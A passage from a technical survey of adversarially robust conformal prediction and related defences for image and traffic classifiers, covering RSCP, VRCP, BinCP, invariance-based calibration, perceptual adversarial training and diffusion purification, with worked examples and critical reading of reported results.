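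The left side holds for the true label with probability at least 1 − α, by the ordinary conformal result. The right side therefore holds at least as often, so a defender who uses q + M as the threshold gets the target coverage under attack.

M is hard to find because an ordinary neural network's output can change sharply after a tiny change to the picture. To get around this, RSCP averages the label's score over many noisy copies of the picture. It makes each copy by adding to every pixel an independent random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (the noise level).

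The average changes slowly because an attacker who shifts the picture by a distance ε only shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by ε. If ε is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the network sees mostly the same copies as before. The worst case is a score that equals 1 exactly where the new cloud is denser and 0 elsewhere. Working out that case shows that an average of p can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. RSCP therefore uses the transformed score

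S̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹( average of s(x + v, y) over the noise v )

and has, for every ℓ2 change of size at most ε,

S̃(x̃, y) ≤ S̃(x, y) + ε/σ

So M is the radius divided by the noise level. Suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.80 for the average score, and the radius is half the noise level, so M is 0.5. On the transformed scale 0.80 becomes 0.84, adding M gives 1.34, and converting back gives a new threshold of about 0.91. The average probability a label needs to enter the set therefore falls from 0.20 to about 0.09. Since the averaged probabilities add up to 1, the most labels the set can hold rises from five to eleven.

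More noise makes the rise smaller, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that a higher noise level gives larger sets at small radii, but the sets grow more slowly as the radius increases. The classifier also has to cope with noise, since Gendler and colleagues observed that a network that can't often produces large, uninformative sets.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment, an attack reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from 90% to about 30%, while RSCP's coverage stayed at or above the target with somewhat larger prediction sets.

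### A gap in the guarantee

The proof of RSCP uses the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute. In practice the defender averages over a finite number of noisy copies, so the estimate has an error that the proof leaves out. Gendler and colleagues mentioned bounding this error as future work. Yan, Romano and Weng, two of whom had worked on RSCP, argued in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) that without such a bound the guarantee is invalid in practice.

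Bounding the error for every calibration example is impractical. If each of 10,000 independent estimates is within its bound with probability 0.999, all of them are within their bounds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. Yan and colleagues avoid the problem by using the estimate as the score. The estimate is random, but the defender computes it the same way for calibration and clean test examples, so the argument from ranks still applies. Sampling error then matters only for the test example, where the proof goes from the estimate to the exact average, allows for the attack, and goes back to an estimate.

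The repaired method, RSCP+, includes a label when

Ŝ(x̃, y) − b ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(q + b) + ε/σ ),  with b = √( −ln β / 2N )

Here Ŝ is the estimated average score, N is the number of noisy copies and β is the probability allowed for each of the two sampling errors. To account for these errors, the defender also calibrates at 1 − α + 2β instead of 1 − α.

The sets are so large because the allowance b is added twice. With Yan and colleagues' settings of N = 256 and β = 0.001, b is about 0.116. Adding b raises a threshold of 0.80 to 0.916, the allowance for the attack raises it to 0.970, and adding b again raises it to about 1.09. No score can exceed 1, so every label enters the set. This happens for any starting threshold above roughly 0.64.

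In the experiments, RSCP+ without further changes also returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet, with the radius again at half the noise level. The guarantee is correct, but the sets do not meet the requirement of being informative.

Using 4,096 copies would reduce b to 0.029 and the final threshold in the example to 0.96, but it would mean running the network 4,096 times for each picture. Yan and colleagues' other remedy, PTT, changes the scores. Raising a threshold adds the most labels when many scores lie just above it, so PTT spreads out the scores near the threshold, using their ranks in a separate held-out set. With 256 copies, this reduced the average to 2.29 labels on CIFAR-10 and 26.06 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, PTT and a tighter error bound reduced the average to 59.12 labels.

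These gains may not carry over to other models. When Jeary and colleagues applied PTT to their own CIFAR-10 network, at a much smaller radius, the sets averaged 8.36 of the 10 labels. The result depended heavily on which examples were in the held-out set, and in many cases the sets contained every label.

### Computing bounds on the network itself

The defender does not need noise if they can bound the network's possible outputs directly. Verification software does this by tracking a region of inputs through the network layer by layer, with an upper and a lower bound for every intermediate value. The result is a range guaranteed to contain every output the region can produce. Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction (VRCP), a method from Jeary and colleagues, uses these ranges in one of two places.

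VRCP-I does the verification at test time. The defender has only the attacked picture x̃, but if x̃ is within ε of the original x, then x is within ε of x̃. The software computes a lower bound on each label's score over the ball of radius ε around x̃, and includes the label in the set if this bound is at most the ordinary threshold q. Since x is in that ball, the bound for the true label is no higher than its score on x, which is at most q with probability at least 1 − α.

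When the limit is not a distance, "x̃ is near x" may not imply "x is near x̃". For example, if an attacker may only insert words into a text, the defender has to consider every text obtainable by deleting words from the one received. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski call this set the inverted ball.

VRCP-C moves the verification to calibration. For each calibration example, the software computes an upper bound on the true label's score over the ball around the picture, and the defender takes the threshold q_B from these bounds. Write s⁺(X, Y) for the same bound on the test example. The proof has the same form as PERCP's:

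P( s(X̃, Y) ≤ q_B ) ≥ P( s⁺(X, Y) ≤ q_B ) ≥ 1 − α

The difference is that the left-hand inequality now holds for every picture in the ball, not only for those that listed attacks produce.

VRCP-C takes less computation to run, because new pictures need no verification. VRCP-I verifies every new picture, but lets the defender choose a different radius for each one without recalibrating. Both also work with norms other than ℓ2. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced ordinary conformal prediction to 87.2% coverage with an average of 1.74 labels, while VRCP-I had 94.7% coverage with 2.26 labels and VRCP-C had 93.1% with 2.34. That radius is only about a quarter of one brightness step on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the customary limit of 8/255 is about thirty times larger.

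Coverage above the target suggests loose bounds. Exact verification takes too long on large networks, and faster approximate methods give ranges that widen from layer to layer. Jeary and colleagues acknowledge that on large networks these ranges would be too wide to be useful. Better verification software would improve VRCP, since the proof holds for any valid bound.

### Reducing the cost

Most later work has tried to get the same guarantee with fewer forward passes (runs of the network on one input). CDF-aware sets (CAS), a 2024 method from the same research group as Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, uses the whole distribution of a label's scores over the noisy copies instead of only their average. This gives a tighter bound and smaller sets than RSCP. But CAS still has to allow for sampling error, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that its sets grow considerably with fewer than 2,000 copies.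 On ImageNet with a 90% target, it still returned all the labels with 2,000 copies.

Their own method, BinCP, reduces each noisy copy to a yes or a no. Does the model give the label at least a probability τ on this copy? The defender fixes the share of copies that have to say yes, for example 60%, and chooses τ so that the true labels of about 90% of the calibration examples pass. To allow for an attack, the defender then lowers the required share p to

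Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

With p = 0.60 and a ratio of 0.5, this is 0.40. A label that passes on 60% of the noisy copies of the clean picture must therefore pass on at least 40% of the noisy copies of any attacked version. The defender accepts every label that reaches 40%.

The formula depends only on p, ε and σ, so the defender computes it once for all pictures. Earlier methods needed a separate bound for each calibration or test example. Yes-or-no counts also allow tighter estimates of the sampling error, and about 150 copies are enough on CIFAR-10. At the radius of 0.02 that Jeary and colleagues used, BinCP's sets were half the size of VRCP's. Some of that difference could come from the networks, since only BinCP's was trained on noisy images.

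RCP1, a method by Zargarbashi and colleagues, can guarantee coverage when the defender calibrates with only one noisy copy of each picture. It applies the bound to the coverage probability of the whole procedure instead of to individual scores. Because this probability is an average over noise, an attack can lower it only gradually. When the radius is half the noise level, calibrating for 96.3% coverage on clean pictures guarantees 90% on attacked ones. RCP1 produced smaller sets on average than methods that use around 100 passes.

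Massena and colleagues change the network instead. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L · d. Some networks have a small constant by design, because no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If the score has constant L, no attack within ε can raise it by more than L · ε. Bounding the score this way takes one ordinary forward pass, without noise or verification software. Massena and colleagues report almost no extra computation compared with ordinary conformal prediction, and smaller prediction sets than earlier robust methods on problems as large as ImageNet. But the defender has to use a network with a small constant, so the method cannot be added to every model already in service.

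Their bound also makes the choice of limit less critical, because a defender can leave the threshold alone and work out how much coverage would remain at each radius. The defender counts the true labels that would stay within the threshold after the largest rise possible at that radius, as with the 19 scores in the cat example. Gendler and colleagues had already proposed a lower bound of this kind, but Massena and colleagues found a mistake in it "of an overfitting flavor", which the CAS paper had repeated. Their correction uses a separate labelled set for the count, and the resulting bounds hold for all radii at once, with a high probability that the defender chooses. The user then gets a curve of guaranteed coverage across radii instead of a guarantee at only one limit.

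The most recent proposal weakens the guarantee to save computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) deals with certificates for ordinary single-label predictions, not prediction sets. A robustness certificate proves that no change to an input within the limit would alter the predicted label. With random noise, this proof typically takes about 2,000 forward passes. The paper's proxy certificate instead checks whether the model gives the label a probability above a cut-off λ on a single noisy copy of the input.

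To set λ, the defender runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled pictures. The pictures the certificate approves are safe, so the proxy can only go wrong on the others. The defender picks the lowest λ that keeps the share of pictures approved by the proxy but not by the certificate within a limit that allows for the attack. For a target of 5%, a radius of 0.14 and a noise level of 0.5, that limit is about 2.7% of the calibration pictures. The results for ImageNet at that radius are below, where the certified ratio is the share of inputs approved.

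| Method | Certified ratio | Passes for the certificate | Passes including the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy, with the full certificate for inputs it rejects | 72.35% | 779 | 829 |

The 50 extra passes produce the prediction, which is a majority vote over 50 noisy copies of the input. The combined method approves more inputs than the full certificate does because the proxy also approves some that the full certificate cannot prove safe.

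The full certificate protects each approved input, up to a small sampling error, whereas the proxy only limits the average share of all inputs that are approved even though an attack has changed their label. If 56% of inputs are approved and 5% of all inputs are wrongly approved, about one approval in eleven is wrong. The measured rate of wrong approvals was lower, at 2.29% of all inputs. The proxy also weakens quickly as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.5, it approves 29% of inputs, while the full certificate approves 55%.

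In the same paper's comparison at radius 0.14, however, the best network with a built-in Lipschitz bound was provably correct on only 41.2% of ImageNet pictures with a single pass. The full noise-based certificate covered 56.1% on a standard network, and the proxy approved correct predictions on 48.5%.

### Limits on distributions

A limit can also apply to the whole collection of scores instead of to each input. Gendler and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Cauchois and colleagues that guarantees coverage as long as the distribution of test scores stays within a certain f-divergence of the distribution of calibration scores. An f-divergence, such as total variation distance, measures how much two distributions differ. Like RSCP, the method raises the threshold. Gendler and colleagues object that f-divergences are notoriously hard to estimate.

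The Lévy–Prokhorov distance is easier to interpret, because it separates small changes to many inputs from large changes to a few. Massena and colleagues point to 2025 work by Aolaritei and colleagues that uses it to add protection against such "global perturbations". Suppose the defender declares that an attack raises the true label's score by at most m, except on a share ρ of inputs, where it may do anything. The new threshold is

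q′ = q(1 − α + ρ) + m

where q(1 − α + ρ) is the ordinary threshold for the higher coverage target 1 − α + ρ. The true label can fall outside the set only if its score rose by more than m, which has probability at most ρ, or if its clean score was already above q(1 − α + ρ), which has probability at most α − ρ. Together these come to at most α.

For the 19 scores in the cat example, with α = 0.10, ρ = 0.03 and m = 0.05, the defender takes the 19th score, 0.91, and adds 0.05. The threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.96, and the set for the clean photograph grows from {cat, dog} to {cat, dog, fox}. In exchange, the guarantee allows for attacks outside any norm ball, such as a rotation or a patch, if they affect no more than 3% of inputs. But an attacker need not stop at 3%, and the defender cannot measure ρ or m for an attack that does not exist yet.

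### Calibrating on the attacker's own mechanism

In some applications, the defender knows a good deal about what an attacker can change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) studied one such application, detecting intrusions in network traffic. The classifiers were open language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each took a description of a network connection as input and assigned it one of five labels, such as normal traffic or a type of attack.

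The sender directly controls some features of a connection, such as the number and size of the packets sent, while the remote host or the network determines others. Li's first method, traffic-aware conformal prediction, randomly changes the controllable features of each calibration example, up to a fixed limit, and updates any features that depend on them. It then uses the altered examples to set the threshold. If the attacker draws changes from the same distribution, calibration and test examples are exchangeable again and the ordinary guarantee applies.

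Li compared this with weighted conformal prediction, a standard method for data whose distribution has shifted. The weighted method gives more weight to the clean calibration examples that resemble the test inputs. The target coverage was 95%. The table shows coverage under random changes for one of the models, Meta's LLaMA3-8B, at the smaller of two limits.

| Data set | Ordinary | Weighted | Matched to the attack |
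|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% |

Li attributes the failure of weighting to a lack of overlap between attacked and clean traffic. When the two look very different, almost all the weight falls on a few calibration examples. On RT-IoT2022 with the larger limit, three repetitions of the weighted method gave coverage of 16%, 73% and 64%.

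Matched calibration restored coverage on all three data sets, but the prediction sets were informative on only one. On HIKARI-2021 they usually held a single label. On CIC-IDS-2018 they averaged 4.2 of the five labels, because the changes had pushed the true label far down the model's ranking and raising the threshold does not change that ranking. The 95% coverage is an average over types of traffic, and coverage for some rare types was as low as 48%. A separate threshold for each type raised the lowest coverage on that data set to 98% but made the prediction sets larger.

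The guarantee assumes random changes, but attackers have no reason to choose at random. Li first tested an attacker who generates 20 random changes and uses a substitute model to pick the most harmful. On CIC-IDS-2018, this overturned 66% to 72% of the target model's correct predictions, yet coverage stayed near 95%. The next attacker also tried 20 changes but could query the target model for the true label's score. This reduced coverage to about 87.5% for LLaMA3-8B and to between 76% and 79% for Qwen3-8B, up to 19 points below the intended 95%. The attacker did not need the model's gradients or the conformal threshold, and Li did not test an attacker who has them.

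Calibrating on the worst of 20 queried changes would have the same problem as PGD's restarts, since the next attacker could try more than 20. Li also proves that the loss of coverage is no larger than the total variation distance between calibration and test scores, but a defender cannot know that distance in advance.

### Scoring only what the attacker cannot reach

Li's second method removes the attacker's influence instead of estimating it. Let O(x) be the set of all versions of a connection x that the attacker can produce, including x itself. Let φ(x) be a reduced description of the connection that is the same for every version:

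φ(x′) = φ(x) for every x′ in O(x)

The model sees only φ(x), so the score has the form s(φ(x), y). The proof that coverage survives any attack is short.

1. The attacker replaces x with some x′ in O(x). Since φ(x′) = φ(x), every label has exactly the same score as before.

2. The attack happens after calibration and cannot alter the threshold. The same labels therefore pass, and the prediction set for x′ is identical to the set for x.

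3. The set for x contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, by the ordinary conformal result, so the set for x′ does too.

An attacker gains nothing by knowing the model, the threshold, the calibration data or even the true label, because all permitted changes lead to the same prediction set.

Li connects this result to other methods through what the paper calls a gap identity. Let G(x, y) be the most that an attacker can raise the score of label y:

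G(x, y) = max over x′ in O(x) of s(φ(x′), y) − s(φ(x), y)

Write S for the true label's clean score and G for G(X, Y). With a fixed threshold q, the coverage lost to the strongest possible attacker is exactly

P( q − G < S ≤ q )

These are the inputs that start within the threshold and that the attacker can push over it. If G never exceeds g, and the density of clean scores near the threshold is at most d, coverage falls by at most d · g. For example, with a density of 0.5 and a largest rise of 0.10, an attack lowers coverage by at most five percentage points.

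Earlier robust methods such as RSCP+ and VRCP use their bounds to change the threshold or the scores, so they guarantee the full 1 − α coverage against any attack within the limit, as invariance does. Li somewhat understates this by presenting earlier methods as bounding G and accepting the remaining loss, while invariance makes G zero. The tradeoff is that RSCP+ and VRCP produce larger sets, while invariance leaves the model with less information.

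On RT-IoT2022, using only unreachable features lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 14 points. Models that used all the features classified more than 99% of clean connections correctly, but the querying attack reduced their accuracy to between 5% and 12% and their coverage to below 1%. Models that used only unreachable features had clean accuracy between 86% and 92%, and the attack had no effect on them. In nine runs with 20 rounds of attack each, the text the model received was byte-for-byte identical to the original. Li tested this defence only on RT-IoT2022, so there is no direct evidence of how it would perform on CIC-IDS-2018, where the querying attack caused the 19-point drop.

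The defense has to delete both the features that the attacker controls directly and those derived from them. A packet rate, for instance, is a packet count divided by a duration, so it changes when the attacker changes the count. In Li's test, a version that kept such derived features lost between 0.5 and 1 point of coverage. To find the derived features, Li's procedure randomly changes the controllable features of each sample connection eight times and discards every other feature that changes.

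A finite number of trials can miss a dependency. Suppose a feature changes for only one random alteration in a thousand. Eight trials on each of 100 connections would miss this dependency about 45% of the time (0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45), but an attacker who searches deliberately might still find it. The theorem is exact if a description is invariant, but the procedure only provides evidence of invariance. Li acknowledges this and claims invariance only for the conditions of the experiment.

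The method also has no useful counterpart for norm balls around photographs. If a description must be the same for any two pictures within ε of each other, it must be the same for all pictures, because a chain of small steps connects any picture to any other. The classifier would then return the same set for a cat and a lorry. Exact invariance is useful only when the attacker cannot change some informative features at all.

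### Attackers who ignore the limit

The usual objection to this approach is that an attacker may ignore the limit by making a larger change or rotating the picture. With photographs, the defender cannot detect this, because measuring the change requires the original and the defender receives only the altered version. The limit is therefore an assumption about attackers, as PERCP's list is, but the guarantee does not depend on how cleverly they search within it.

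Defenders can reply that the physical world or a system's design enforces some limits. For example, a sender cannot directly edit a measurement that the remote host makes, and a fraud detector could rely on fields that the bank's own servers record. If the limit describes what an attacker is able to do, the attacker cannot exceed it, so the guarantee does not depend on the attacker choosing to stay within it.

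Such a limit has to be true of the real system, but this is hard to establish even in Li's example. Li's procedure retained five features, including the connection's duration and the number of packets that come back from the other side. The software that simulated the attacks never changed these features, but on a live network an attacker could presumably keep a connection open longer or send requests that draw longer replies. Li notes that the simulation checks whether the numbers in a record are consistent with each other, not whether someone could produce them with actual packets. To rely on the guarantee, a defender would have to test which features change when a real sender behaves differently.

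## Training for robustness that carries over to unseen attacks

A defender who cannot list the possible attacks or find a limit that attackers must respect can still try to make the classifier harder to fool. Many different attack algorithms may exploit the same weaknesses, such as reliance on fine patterns that help with ordinary photographs but that a tiny change can reverse. If so, a model that has learned not to rely on those patterns should also resist attacks that nobody has thought of.

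Some evidence suggests that different attacks exploit the same weaknesses. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) found that almost every image vulnerable to an ℓ2 attack or to a spatial attack (one that slightly shifts pixels) was also vulnerable to a single broader attack. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained a detector on two attacks and tested it on four others, where it was 93.5% to 97.5% accurate. Different attacks therefore seem to leave similar traces, although this is little evidence about an attacker who tries to remove them.

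Robustness from ordinary adversarial training does not carry over well to unseen attacks. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a model trained on ℓ∞ attacks classified 49.0% of images correctly under such attacks but only 4.8% under spatial ones. A model trained on spatial attacks was right on 53.9% of images under spatial attacks and 0.1% under ℓ∞ attacks. Any case for training as a defense against unseen attacks therefore needs better training methods and an explanation of when robustness carries over.

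### When robustness carries over

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) formalized the problem in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. The defender trains against a source threat model S, and the attacker later uses a target threat model T. For each input x, S(x) and T(x) are the sets of altered versions that the two threat models allow. The attacker is unforeseen if T allows everything that S does and more. If T allows no more than S, the attacker is foreseen, even if it uses a new search algorithm.

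The loss of a model f under a threat model N is an average over inputs, with the most harmful allowed version of each:

L_N(f) = average of max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y)

The defender can measure this only on a finite training set and only for S. Call that measured value L̂_S(f). The difference between the loss the defender will suffer and the loss the defender measured has two parts:

L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [ L_T(f) − L_S(f) ] + [ L_S(f) − L̂_S(f) ]

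The first bracket is the gap between threat models. The second is the sampling gap, which comes from having finitely many examples and had already been studied in earlier theory. If the measured loss is 0.55, the true loss under S is 0.60 and the loss under T is 1.00, the gap between threat models is 0.40 and the sampling gap is 0.05. More training data can reduce only the sampling gap.

To bound the gap between threat models, Dai and colleagues divide the model into a feature extractor h, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a classifier on top of it. They define the variation of h as the average, over inputs, of the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions:

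V(h, N) = average of max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖

The argument for the bound is short. Take the most harmful version of a picture under T and the most harmful one under S. Both belong to T(x), so the distance between their features is at most the largest distance in the definition. If moving the features by one unit can change the loss by at most c, then averaging over inputs gives

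L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ c · V(h, T)

A defender who does not know T cannot compute V(h, T). The bound becomes useful only with what the paper calls an expansion function, a rule w that limits the variation under T in terms of the variation under S:

V(h, T) ≤ w( V(h, S) )

The rule must hold for every feature extractor the defender might end up with, and w(v) must shrink to zero as v does. Dai and colleagues prove that such a rule exists for linear feature extractors and norm balls, under a mild condition. For example, if T is an ℓ2 ball with twice the radius of S, the variation doubles, so w(v) = 2v.

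No such rule exists if S contains only the unaltered picture, because the variation under S is then always zero, whatever the variation under T. A flexible enough network could cause the same problem by giving constant features throughout the source region and very different ones just outside it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether an expansion function exists for neural networks. For each of two source threat models, they measured variation on 315 saved versions of networks and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. This is encouraging, but it covers only networks they had already trained and pairs of norm balls they already knew.

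### Reducing variation during training

The bound suggests training a model to have low variation under S as well as low loss. Variation regularisation adds the variation to the quantity that training minimises:

loss under S + λ · variation under S

Here λ sets how much the variation counts. Suppose that c = 1 and w(v) = 2v, and compare two models.

| | Loss under S | Variation under S | Objective with λ = 1 | Bound on the loss under T |
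|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 + 0.20 = 0.85 |

Ordinary adversarial training would choose model A because it does better on the known attack. With regularisation, model B has the lower objective and also a much lower bound on the unseen attack. The defender can make this choice without knowing w, since any such rule increases with v.

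In the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, adding regularisation to a model trained on ℓ∞ attacks raised accuracy from 4.38% to 18.62% against an attacker who could also use spatial attacks, and from 2.48% to 12.59% against all the tested attacks combined. Accuracy on the source attack stayed about the same, but accuracy on clean images fell from 82.83% to 72.91%. The attacks had access to the model, and the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests used AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The regularised model is still a weak defence, since it fails on about seven images in eight against the combined attacks. Dai and colleagues also warn that their bound can be loose and may predict the loss on unseen attacks poorly.

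### Training against changes that people do not notice

Another option is to choose a source threat model so broad that few attacks fall outside it. Laidlaw and colleagues argued that the natural choice is the set of all changes that people cannot see. Nobody can write that set down exactly, so they approximated it with LPIPS, a distance that another neural network computes. Both pictures go through the network, and LPIPS is the distance between its internal responses φ to them, after rescaling:

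d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

To check this against human perception, they showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven types of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference. Equally visible attacks had similar LPIPS distances but widely varying ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances, so an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball large enough to include all of them would also include changes too large to train against.

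Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a model on the worst image that a search can find within a chosen LPIPS distance of each training image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. "All four" is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under all four attacks in the preceding columns, and the last column gives accuracy under a strong attack that searches the LPIPS region directly.

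| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| On the worst of all four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

PAT did better against the four attacks together than a model trained on all of them, which is probably the best early evidence that robustness can carry over to unseen attacks. But PAT lost a lot of clean accuracy, and its accuracy fell to 9.8% under the strongest attack of the kind it had trained against. In 2022, adding variation regularisation to PAT raised that figure to 30.8%, but accuracy against the four attacks together rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

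It is also unclear how much of PAT's success comes from using a perceptual distance. In *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021) used a training attack that, like PAT's, penalizes the size of the change rather than setting a fixed limit, but measures that size with the plain ℓ2 distance instead of LPIPS. Average accuracy on unseen attacks on CIFAR-10 was 5.9 points higher than with the best earlier methods. They argue that LPIPS responds mainly to the foreground object, so a training attack that uses it concentrates its changes in the background.

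### Purifying the input before classifying it

Purification tries to undo the attack without changing the classifier. A generative model trained on natural images moves each input back towards natural data before it reaches the classifier. Because the generative model can be trained without attacked examples, its developers hoped it would work equally well against all attacks.

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced, does this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise gradually. It first adds random noise to the input x,

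x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

where a is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise. The hope is that the noise drowns out the attacker's small changes, and that the model restores the cat without restoring the attack.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked pictures closer to that of clean ones, whatever the attack. But the theorem does not limit how far apart the distributions remain at a given noise level, and it does not account for labels. If an attacker replaced every cat with a dog and every dog with a cat, the overall distribution of pictures might not change, yet every label would be wrong. A coverage guarantee would need the pairs of purified picture and true label to have nearly the same distribution with and without the attack. For example, if the total variation distance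 between those two distributions were at most 0.03, coverage would fall by at most three percentage points.

The defender also has to choose the noise level in advance, high enough to remove the attack but low enough to keep the object in the image recognisable. In the 2022 experiments, the best level for spatial attacks was twice the best level for ℓ∞ attacks on the paper's scale. So purification depends on an assumption about the attack, though a less explicit one than a norm ball. Nie and colleagues also report that DiffPure cannot defend against colour changes, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

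In its original tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 70.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 70.9% under ℓ2 attacks, far ahead of the trained models of the time. Under spatial attacks it had 55.0%, less than PAT's 64.5%. These tests were adaptive and computed gradients through the whole purification process, but later researchers found them too weak. *ADBM* (2024), which trains the diffusion model for purification, warned that existing tests of DiffPure "may inadvertently give a false sense of security". Under a later ℓ∞ test, which used exact gradients and 200 steps of PGD, DiffPure's accuracy was 42.2%.

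### AMRM-Pure on attacks outside its tuning

Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, use a different sign of an attack. Their generative model cuts a picture into patches, hides some of them, and reconstructs each hidden patch by working out which visible ones are relevant to it. Attacks that people can't see disturb these relations badly, so the reconstruction gets much worse. AMRM-Pure in effect uses PGD for defence, reversing this damage by adjusting the input in small steps, within a fixed limit, to reduce the reconstruction error.

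The strongest version builds on MaskDiT, a diffusion model that works with hidden patches, which the defender also tunes to help the classifier under ℓ∞ attacks. Dou and colleagues then tested it on ℓ1 attacks (which limit the sum of all changes) and ℓ2 attacks. The main adaptive test ran 200 steps of PGD on 512 images per data set, averaging exact gradients over 20 random draws at each step. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

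| Method | CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-100, ℓ1 | CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | SVHN, ℓ1 | SVHN, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 44.30 | 60.80 | 13.51 | 27.53 | 46.10 | 63.30 |
| ADBM | 49.60 | 63.30 | – | – | 51.20 | 65.70 |
| AMRM-Pure (tuned, MaskDiT) | 65.11 | 73.57 | 41.15 | 43.27 | 55.53 | 70.18 |

This is a large improvement on DiffPure, and the adaptive test makes it much more credible than the early purification results. The exact size of the lead is less certain, because the paper reports 69.57%, 73.57% and 75.50% in different places for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. In the comparison that uses the lowest figure, the lead over ADBM is about three points instead of ten. The generative model also matters a great deal, since a tuned version on a simpler model had almost the same accuracy as DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

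However, the unseen attacks were no harder than the known one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 62.13% under the ℓ∞ attack used for tuning and higher under both unseen attacks. The changes that the attacks allow also overlap. An ℓ2 change of size 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each by about 4.6/255, well within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. By Dai and colleagues' definition, the right test would let the attacker choose among all three types for each image, and accuracy could not then exceed 62.13%. Rotations, patches and recolouring would be a more demanding test than another norm.

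The evidence for other purifiers from 2026 is weaker. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 67.9%, 66.9% and 63.9% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. These results are similar across the three norms, but the attacks used BPDA, which approximates gradients it cannot compute. DiffPure kept 78.53% accuracy under a BPDA attack in Dou and colleagues' tests, while exact gradients reduced it to 42.2% on a different network. *NADD* (2026) stresses that purification is independent of the norm an attacker uses. It outperforms adversarial training under AutoAttack but not under PGD, and Dou and colleagues consider AutoAttack too lenient on diffusion models.

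In some papers, "unknown" means only that the attacker does not know the defence. *MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a noise remover on attacks made with several models, to protect against attacks made with other models. It stopped 95.1% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 71.5% on a reduced version of ImageNet, but those attackers had no access to the protected classifier or the noise remover. Accuracy can fall sharply when attackers know about the defence. In tests on web-shop pages, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found that image compression, a form of purification, gave 40.0% accuracy against attackers who did not know about it and 8.3% against those who did.

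### One model for many attack strengths

A less ambitious goal is robustness to known attacks of unknown strength. Adversarial training tends to work best at the strength used in training, so a defender might need many models. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) replaces them with a single network that takes the strength as an extra input. A small module uses this number to rescale and shift the network's internal features, and adds 4.6% more parameters. Training draws the strength at random from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, with extra weight on 0.

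Hou and Liu then tested the single model on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD attacks at strengths not used in training. Its accuracy was 64.04%, 57.63% and 51.35% at 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255, about three to four points higher than that of the best model trained at one fixed strength. But the training covered 8/255, and every image within 7/255 of the original is also within 8/255, so this attacker is foreseen in Dai and colleagues' terms.

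The results also depend on the attack. Hou and Liu state that their model matches or surpasses the best specialised one under all the attacks they tried, but their own figures contradict this. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy in per cent was:

| Network | Attack | Model trained only at 8/255 | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 43.10 | 45.16 |
| ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 31.29 | 25.28 |
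| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 45.09 | 46.63 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack | 37.51 | 24.47 |

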